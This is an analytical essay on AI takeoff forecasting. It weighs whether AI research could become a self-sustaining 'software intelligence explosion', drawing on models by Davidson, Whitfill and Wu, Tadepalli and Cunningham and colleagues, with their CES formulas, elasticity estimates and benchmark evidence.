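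The best argument for a wide gap is that AI's strengths differ from people's, so it may be able to automate a fifth of all tasks long before it can do the rest. AI can learn from enormous amounts of data, remember most of it and work without getting tired or bored. It does best when answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. As a historical comparison, Davidson suggests that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, but tractors did not bring the remaining tasks close to being automated. Davidson also saw a hint of a wide gap in benchmarks. Extrapolating from the GPT models in 2023, Davidson expected some language benchmarks to need about 10,000 times more training than others, and tasks across the whole economy vary more than benchmarks do.

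Davidson points out that the comparisons with brains largely leave out this argument because they treat intelligence as a single scale. Benchmark scores give some support to a single scale, but not for the last tasks, which by definition no model can do.

Recent evidence favours a wide gap across the economy. AI can prove new theorems yet fail to transcribe music, so the tasks that are hard for AI are evidently not the same ones that are hard for people. Within software, the evidence is more favourable to a narrow gap. Davidson worried that tasks lasting months might need perhaps 100,000 times more training than tasks lasting seconds. But METR's time horizon for software tasks grew more than a hundredfold in under three years, so the longer tasks came within reach soon after the short ones.

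The gap could therefore be narrow for AI research and wide for everything else. That would support the order of events the AI Futures Project expects, in which AI first automates its own development and then uses the results to automate the remaining tasks. It would also mean that we might learn little from a fast takeoff in AI research about the automation of nurses' or electricians' work until much later.

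Different observations would change each model's forecast. The most useful data for Davidson's model would be the effective compute at which AI can do 20%, 40% and 60% of tasks. If each tenfold increase in compute unlocked fewer tasks than the one before, Davidson's curve would have the wrong shape and takeoff would last longer. Davidson concedes that there is no straightforward way to measure these shares. In *GATE*, investors would respond to the same data by changing how much they spend.

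In Korinek and Suh's model, the outcome depends on whether each tenfold increase in computing power automates a constant number of tasks or a constant fraction of those still left to humans. This is difficult to settle early, because the two cases can look alike until machines do more than 90% of the work. A better test would be to list the tasks that no AI system can do and see whether new models start to succeed at them or only become more reliable at tasks that AI can already do.

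The AI Futures Project's forecasts can be tested sooner. If laboratories automated nearly all their coding and AI still had poor research judgement several years later, the project would have to lengthen its second step or reduce the speed-up from coding. Evidence that AI's judgement was improving as fast as its coding would support a shorter second step or a larger speed-up. Laboratories could help to settle this by publishing the share of technical advances that AI produces, one of the measures that Cunningham and colleagues ask for.

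## Can more AI researchers make up for scarce computing power?

If AI's research judgement caught up with its coding, a laboratory could put millions of AI systems to work as researchers at once. They would still have to test their ideas, which in machine learning usually means training a model and measuring the result. The computing power for these tests, called experiment compute, is already a large expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models it released.

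Copying an AI researcher takes very little time, but building a data centre takes a year or more. If researchers and experiments are strong complements, most of the copies would spend their time waiting for results. This is one of the main objections to a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware held fixed. AI researchers also need chips to run on, which could leave fewer for experiments, but the objection would hold even if they needed none. Tadepalli sets the objection aside and models only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

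### The most that unlimited researchers could add

Let K be the amount of experiment compute, L the amount of research labour (human or artificial), and R the research effort they produce together. If γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, the CES function is:

R = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Set K and L to 1 at the start and then increase only L. When σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero, so the largest possible speed-up is:

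maximum R = γ^(1/ρ) = (1/γ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table gives R for equal weights (γ = 0.5) and a fixed amount of compute.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | unlimited |

The top and bottom rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times as much labour, but by a factor of 500 with a million times as much. A forecast of the first stage of automated research can therefore be roughly right even if its estimate of σ is bad, but a forecast of the later stages can't.

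The ceiling also depends on γ, which equals compute's share of research spending if a company minimises its costs. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so its γ would be about 0.6. With that value, the ceiling falls from 32 to 13 when σ is 0.83, and from 5.7 to 3.6 when σ is 0.71. A laboratory at its ceiling might still slow down, because the same effort produces smaller improvements each year if ideas get harder to find.

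### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ from AI companies' own data. They covered DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Over those years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies always chose the cheapest way to do a given amount of research, their response to the price change indicates how easily one input can replace the other. With H for the number of staff, w for the wage and r for the price of a unit of compute, the relationship is:

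ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

The constant differs between companies, so lasting differences between them don't affect the estimate.

The first version of Whitfill and Wu's model gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses six times as much compute per employee. Compute and researchers are then strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

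Their second version measures compute by the number of large experiments it can pay for. The idea is that a laboratory training a huge model learns little from tiny ones, so the size of a useful experiment grows with the frontier. If T is the compute that goes into training the laboratory's own frontier models, the number of near-frontier experiments is:

E = x × K/T

Here x allows for extrapolation from smaller runs, and equals 1,000 if a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative. With E in place of K in the CES function, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that laboratories need researchers and frontier experiments in fixed proportions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and treats experiment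 compute as the only input to research, partly because this simplifies the mathematics.

### Why one assumption reverses the answer

Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages and staff numbers stay the same. A lab responds by using 100 times as much compute for research, and its largest training run also grows 100-fold.

| | Input is compute | Input is frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
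| Price relative to wages | falls to a tenth | rises tenfold |
| Amount per researcher | rises 100-fold | stays the same |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0 |

The laboratory spends ten times as much on research compute in both columns. In the first, compute has become cheap and the laboratory buys far more of it, as companies do with substitutes. In the second, each experiment has become ten times as expensive, and the laboratory pays the higher price instead of running fewer experiments and hiring more people.

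The assumption also affects what would happen once AI does the research. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of human researchers could also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

In a 2025 essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that this reasoning overlooks gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory doubles this efficiency, training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power. The laboratory can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of that ability, so research effort doubles even when σ is zero. An explosion would still require that ideas not become harder to find too quickly, but the shortage of chips would no longer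 rule it out.

More efficient algorithms would not ease the shortage of computing power if experiments must keep up with frontier models. The same algorithms would let the laboratory train a more capable frontier model, so useful experiments would become more demanding and the gain in efficiency would cancel out. The laboratory could avoid this for a while by using the algorithms to reduce the computing power its best models need, instead of making them more capable, but experiments on those models might not teach it how to build better ones.

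### How far to trust the two estimates

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed a lot.

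The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, not one to three, though the two figures may define experiments differently. A commenter on an early version of the paper calculated that its method put OpenAI's research compute at about $30 million, but the company had reportedly spent at least $1 billion. Whitfill replied, correctly, that an error of constant size would not affect σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant.

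The other data have flaws too. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The dataset has only 27 observations, one per company per year. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the data, the uncertainty of both estimates roughly doubled.

Another commenter doubted that AI companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. An extra researcher seemed to add more than an extra chip, yet the companies spent more on chips. This could happen if they can't hire and train people as fast as they want, or if they get discounts for buying chips in bulk. Either would bias the estimates.

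Whitfill and Wu write that their results were qualitatively similar in every check. The first estimate fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. But it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and a value below 1 indicates complements, though this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from 1. The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13. They also point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the answer, but it changed completely. This is evidence against the first version, but it doesn't show that the second is right. By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, were calling the findings inconclusive.

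### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Forethought expects that AI researchers could learn what they need from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of a laboratory's compute. It argues that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it has not.

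The argument is weaker for a single company than for the world. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can also spend 100 times as much on experiments. Later in 2025, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill treated the question as open. They wrote that compute would be less of a bottleneck if methods that work in small training runs easily carry over to large ones, and that someone should test this.

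AI researchers are unsure as well. Those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* disagreed about how far many small experiments could replace large ones. Some algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale. The researchers also said that most of the work in a small experiment is writing the code. AI that codes well therefore makes small experiments much easier to run, but helps little with large ones.

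Many past improvements in AI took little computing power to develop. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took no more computing power to develop than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A similar share needed no more than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter took negligible computing power, often because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

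These figures cover only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea. They leave out failed attempts and most later large-scale tests, which may have used far more computation. Among the improvements that took significant computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that trend continued, a typical improvement in this group would take around 10²⁴ calculations by 2028, still only a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest models of 2025 took to train.

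### How much past progress depended on scale

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed improvements from a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. At small scale, the improvements they tested, combined with published estimates for those they couldn't test, accounted for less than a 100-fold gain.

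They then trained models of several sizes to compare the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The table shows their reconstruction for the amounts of computing power that developers used in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain in efficiency |
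|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| **All together** | **about 3,360-fold** |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 88% of the total, and their benefits depend on the scale of training. The result is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and it is sensitive to how well LSTMs would have performed at sizes nobody trained. The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

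These results undermine Forethought's historical argument. If much of the measured progress came from using the same few inventions at ever larger scale, steady progress doesn't show that laboratories kept making discoveries without near-frontier experiments. Gundlach and colleagues add that an important invention may look unimpressive in a small test. For example, researchers proposed a rule in 2020 for balancing model size and data that called for too little data, partly because their models were small. Others corrected it in 2022.

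The Transformer is an example of an invention that took little computing power to find. By Barnett's estimate, all the experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, on one machine with eight chips. Its advantage grew with scale but was already noticeable in those experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers could find more inventions of this kind, but they would be more likely to miss those that help only when a model is very large.

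Whether they could benefit from what they found is a further question. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. However, Ho and colleagues point out that if gains depend on scale, better algorithms may add more capability at a large fixed budget than at a small one, and a leading laboratory would start with an enormous one. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the pessimistic extreme with a formula for AI capability, C, in terms of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T:

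C = min(A, T) × T

Once A is greater than T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

### Better researchers as well as more of them

Estimates of σ describe the effect of adding workers to a company, not of making them smarter or faster at thinking. Forethought considers this a serious gap and cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. Ho and Whitfill agree that the usual models count researchers and neglect intelligence, but they think the correction could go in either direction because there is hardly any data on how intelligence affects research.

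There is now some data on one part of this question, the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI system wrote the code and ran each experiment on a single H100, for up to 40 hours of chip time in total. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. The experts needed 2.3 times as much chip time as the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.4). For leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

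In the CES function, a gain like this raises K instead of L. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others learn from two has in effect doubled the supply of compute, and that helps even if σ is zero. This is the best evidence so far for Forethought's side, but the problems gave quick feedback and all fit on one chip, so the test can't show whether good judgement reduces the need for frontier-scale runs. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of chip time, improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. The gains from choosing better experiments must also end eventually, once no experiment is wasted.

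For some AI agents, poor judgement has been a tighter limit than compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents repeated eight research projects with much faster chips. The average review score of their papers didn't improve, going from 4.51 to 4.26, and the researchers blamed how the agents had designed their experiments. More thinking doesn't always help either. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents trained other models to do better on benchmarks. On the hardest benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems, an extra 14 million tokens (pieces of text) of the agent's own work led to one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agent spent the extra effort refining its initial strategy instead of looking for a better one.

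More chips would have helped these agents little. As agents' judgement improves, compute becomes more likely to be the weakest link, so their successors may benefit more from extra chips.

### Stretching the formula

Epoch AI made the argument based on American manufacturing. Using a study that estimated σ at 0.7, it concluded that a software intelligence explosion would end before algorithms became ten times more efficient. Forethought objects that such studies typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automated research could increase labour many thousands of times with the same chips. No one has tested whether σ stays constant over such a range.

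Forethought also notes that estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to develop methods suited to the new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. In principle, they could even replace chips altogether by doing a neural network's calculations themselves, although this would be hopelessly impractical.

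Ho and Whitfill agree that researchers are stretching their formulas too far, but in their example the formula overstates what more researchers could achieve. The standard growth model implies that unlimited researchers would produce unlimited progress almost immediately. But even with plentiful chips, infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries would still have to come one after another.

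One commenter on Forethought's essay used the history of AI to argue against a low σ. Since 2012, the compute available for experiments has grown by a factor of about 100 million, and research labour by perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If σ were well below 1, labour should now be so scarce relative to compute that extra chips would be almost no use, yet laboratories still want more of both. Davidson accepted this as strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute. It is much weaker evidence against a low σ for frontier experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way. The history is therefore compatible with both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, since each defines the input differently.

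Davidson bases his own range for σ, between 0.83 and 1, on what he thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could achieve. He finds a maximum speed-up of less than ten implausible, and even 30 seems low to him. He gives a 10–40% chance that algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year without extra hardware. He also argues that values within his range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. They seem to diverge sooner in the table above, where 1,000 times as much labour gives a speed-up of 10 at one end of the range and 32 at the other.

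### The experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill want researchers to replace these arguments with experiments. They mainly propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how well improvements found in small training runs hold up in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better data instead of better algorithms. They acknowledge that few organisations could afford tests at the largest scale.

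In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a randomised trial of this kind among the studies they would like to see. Because it would be expensive, they suggest using AI systems as the researchers instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Several studies from 2026 come close to parts of the trial. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the compute budget fixed and changed the researcher. *AIRA_2* (2026) came closer to keeping the researcher fixed and changing the compute. In earlier systems, an agent with one chip had to wait whenever it ran a compute-heavy experiment. Giving it a pool of chips increased the number of experiments in proportion, though progress may not increase at the same rate. METR (2026) compares the returns to spending on agents and on people, and describes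 agents as the better use of money at small budgets and the worse use at large ones. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment in which experimenters can vary an AI researcher's total budget and hold everything else fixed. The agent decides how to divide the money between producing data, training models and evaluating them, so isolating the effect of compute would require further controls.

Any such trial would need to change the inputs by a lot. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if σ is 2.58. Few managers could tell those increases apart in a survey, and a small trial might not detect the difference either. Ten times as many researchers would multiply effort by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.6 if σ is 2.58.

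## Can AI research speed itself up while people still do part of it?

In Tadepalli's model, AI research can speed itself up while people still do some of the tasks, if the share of tasks people do shrinks quickly enough and AI becomes cheap enough to run on the rest. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that even full automation of AI research would not guarantee one, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

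### When AI does all the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start with the simpler case of AI that can do every research task. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Research still gets harder in the second case, but the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. If that pattern continued indefinitely, progress would become infinite within eight months, but physical limits would slow it first.

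Returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson count better abilities as well as greater efficiency, so an improvement that helps research as much as twice as many AI researchers is one doubling. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. Therefore:

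time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. In the example, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Software can still improve a lot when r is below 1 and progress is slowing. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, the next three doublings take 41, 55 and 74 days, and software improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 8 days.

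Researchers can compare growth in software efficiency with growth in human research effort to estimate r before AI does any research. For image recognition, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI is between 1 and 4, because the efficiency figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training.

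Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They also began with 1.4 for image recognition and raised it to about 4 for the same reasons. They then cut it to 1.2, mainly because the supply of chips would no longer grow and the easiest improvements would be gone by the time AI could do all the research. These adjustments are much larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1, so the historical data can't settle whether progress would accelerate.

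Their forecast begins when a company can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would.

The immediate jump accounts for nearly all of this. Forethought assumes that software has provided half of recent AI progress, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. If software progress jumped by the assumed amounts and then stayed at that speed, the chances would be about 60% and 17%, close to the 57% and 18% in the full simulations. Returns to research make little difference in the first year because many AI researchers working in parallel duplicate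 one another's efforts and share a fixed supply of experiments. With r at 1.2, each doubling initially takes only about 3% less time than the one before. r matters more for how long fast progress lasts.

### More AI labour, or more tasks that AI can do

Tadepalli considers the period before full automation, in which AI can do a growing share of research tasks. A laboratory has a fixed number of human researchers, L, and a fixed amount of inference compute. The tasks are complements, so σ is below 1. AI can improve in two ways:

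- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do, α.
- **Efficiency** is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute. It determines the total supply of AI labour, X, which Tadepalli measures in human researchers.

If the laboratory assigns people and AI to tasks in the best possible way, its research effort is:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

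This holds as long as there is enough AI labour to keep up with the people across all the tasks AI can do. Otherwise, some people return to those tasks and research effort is L + X. The table shows research effort relative to people working alone, using the formula with σ = 0.5.

| AI labour per human researcher | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
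| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 93 | 926 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour raises research effort by just 10%, because people can't keep up on the other half. With ten units of AI labour per person, going from 90% to 99% automation adds nothing, because it spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Large gains need both more AI labour and the automation of more tasks.

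### Why both must be fast enough

A self-sustaining acceleration also requires each kind of improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of research. Let A be the level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A makes AI η% (eta) more efficient and shrinks the human share of tasks by μ% (mu). The growth rate of A is proportional to:

R^λ ÷ A^β

Here β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ (lambda) is below 1 if parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. Growth speeds up only if R^λ rises faster than A^β.

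Research effort has two upper limits. It cannot exceed the total supply of labour, L + X, which in the long run grows like A^η. Nor can it exceed what people allow when AI labour is unlimited, L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)), which grows like A^(μ/(1 − σ)). Eventually research effort grows as fast as the slower of these limits. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires both of these numbers to be above 1:

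efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are r for efficiency alone, meaning the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by people doubles for the same increase in research. If one is 3 and the other is 0.8, progress eventually slows down just as it would if both were 0.8.

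### From time horizons to the human share

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli therefore uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the human share of the work shrinks, assuming that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer.

The calculation also needs to know how much research time goes into tasks of each length. Tadepalli uses the METR tasks that people have completed and fits a Pareto tail to those longer than four hours. In a Pareto tail, each doubling of length leaves the same fraction of the remaining working hours in still longer tasks. If h is the time horizon, then:

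human share = a constant × h^(−k)

The estimate of k is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates 1 − 2^(−1.31), or 60%, of the work that people still do. Two doublings, from 8 hours to 32, would leave people with 16% of the work they did at 8 hours.

The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but more computing power for training caused part of that growth, and a software intelligence explosion would have to do without it. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, which is enough to shrink the human share by about 69% a year. Over a similar period, staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Using continuous growth rates, in which a doubling every year is 0.69, the estimate is:

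capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

The numerator contains k, software's share and the growth of the horizon, and the denominator contains 1 − σ and the growth of staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.92, so efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit set by people about 11-fold but makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that acceleration requires.

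The Pareto tail is a weak part of the argument. It is based on only 15 tasks, the longest taking 18.5 hours, but AI research includes projects that last for months. Leaving those out probably makes long tasks look rarer than they are. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52, which would reduce capability returns to about 1.4.

The formula is also more believable as an estimate of a rate than of a level. In Tadepalli's sample, tasks longer than four hours take up 74% of the working time. An AI system with a 12-hour horizon could already do about 82% of the work, although it would fail half the time on tasks near that length.

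### What the 49% means

Tadepalli varied all the inputs in 200,000 simulations. Capability returns were above 1 in 85% of them and efficiency returns in 56%. Both were above 1 in 49%, only capability returns in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% is the share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable ranges would give a different figure. Tadepalli does not treat it as the probability of an explosion.

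The most important unknown is how fast AI is becoming more efficient. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli's baseline combines four estimates of the rate, ranging from about 9% a year to 3.2-fold a year. The highest is based on the falling price, adjusted for cheaper hardware, of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on science questions. It has half the weight, and the other three have a sixth each.

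The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues' finding that, between 2012 and 2023, improvements that help equally at every scale made training only 2.6 times as efficient. If this is the right measure for a fixed stock of chips, efficiency returns are about 0.1 and an explosion is impossible. The highest estimate on its own gives returns of about 1.4. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether algorithms would keep improving if laboratories stopped increasing the scale of training.

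What counts as research effort can also change the answer. Tadepalli's baseline counts only people. If growing experiment compute also counts, research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and efficiency returns fall to 0.8. By this measure, each past doubling of efficiency took more effort, which makes future acceleration less likely.

### Strict weak links barely change the result

If σ is 0, the strictest weakest-link case, capability returns are still about 1.35 with Tadepalli's other baseline values. Each doubling of cumulative research then divides the human share of tasks by about 2.5. Once researchers have moved to the remaining tasks, the limit on research effort is about 2.5 times as high, which is more than the factor of 2 required for an explosion. Weak links therefore don't prevent an explosion, even in this case, if they are automated this quickly.

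Tadepalli finds that σ accounts for only 2% of the uncertainty. It affects only the capability condition, which usually holds anyway. In the 44% of simulations where efficiency returns are too low, changing σ makes no difference.

This result depends on researchers moving freely to the remaining tasks. If they all stayed where they were, capability returns would be σ times as large, so returns would be zero when σ is 0. The capability condition would then hold only if σ were above about 0.43, with the other parameters at their baseline values.

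The 2% figure also applies only to whether acceleration eventually sustains itself. σ still has a large effect on how much research gets done along the way. With 99% of tasks automated and 1,000 units of AI labour per person, research effort is 926 times its original level if σ is 0.5, but only 100 times if σ is 0.

### Tasks that are short but hard

The model ranks all research tasks by a single measure of difficulty, their length. AI agents' failures don't follow length that closely, and on freelance projects their success rate hardly depends on it. METR's tasks are also less messy than real research. On average, they have about three of the 16 features METR uses to rate messiness.

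Suppose 2% of research time goes into tasks that AI can't do, no matter how short they are, such as noticing that an exciting result comes from a bug. The human share then stops shrinking at 2%, and acceleration must end. Research effort can reach at most 50 times its original level if σ is 0, and at most 2,500 times if σ is 0.5. In this case, σ determines whether the acceleration ends early or only after AI has changed drastically.

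Tadepalli also leaves out experiment compute, and a shortage of it could stall progress even if both conditions held. Another omission makes an explosion look less likely, because the model treats superhuman judgement about research directions as simply more work on that task. Some forecasts, including the AI Futures Project's, give such judgement a much larger role. If it led to discoveries that any number of ordinary researchers would miss, progress could accelerate even though Tadepalli's efficiency condition appeared to fail.

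### Measuring the feedback loop today

Cunningham and colleagues avoid listing tasks and try to measure the whole feedback loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves the algorithms. They describe each step with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities gives the strength of the loop. After they adjust the first one for the growing difficulty of research, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

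return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

For the return to research, they use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year and they assume that research effort has too. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so the loop sustains itself only if 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or about 15% more effort per point.

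Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which the estimate spreads evenly over the 16 points. At this rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, less than the 100% required.

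Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and an engineer's productivity is only one part of research effort. But the gain per point could have increased recently, which an average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the loop has been too weak on average since early 2025 than that it is too weak now. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise.

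### Narrow acceleration and short spurts

An acceleration in AI research might not spread to other work. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback loop involves only narrow capabilities, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI improved slowly at nursing or running a business.

Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they continue to benefit from better algorithms. Suppose each 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvements by 1.2%, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but also makes the next one 0.3% less beneficial to broad capabilities. The total for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so their growth slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates. This might happen if broad capabilities depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. But an AI system that is good only at improving algorithms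 might discover how to learn efficiently from experience, and progress would then spread quickly.

The acceleration might also stop within AI research itself. Suppose training a model requires two algorithms, and AI helps to improve only the second. If their computing costs add up, overall efficiency, A, depends on the efficiency of each:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Apart from a constant, this is the CES function with σ = 0.5. If the two algorithms start out equal, improving only the second can at most double overall efficiency. AI-driven progress at a laboratory might speed up sharply for a few months and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the first algorithm.

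Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models. Some of the easily checked work also has little room for improvement. If code already uses half a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

Agents show a similar pattern when they work on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. METR found that agents made their first gains cheaply but almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run. This is evidence that easy improvements run out, though it covers only one task and a better agent might find more of them.

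### Why the two papers reach different conclusions

Tadepalli finds a software intelligence explosion plausible, whereas Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is probably too weak at present to produce one. Their estimates of the return to research are almost the same (1.07 and 1, respectively), but they differ over how much improvements in AI add to research effort.

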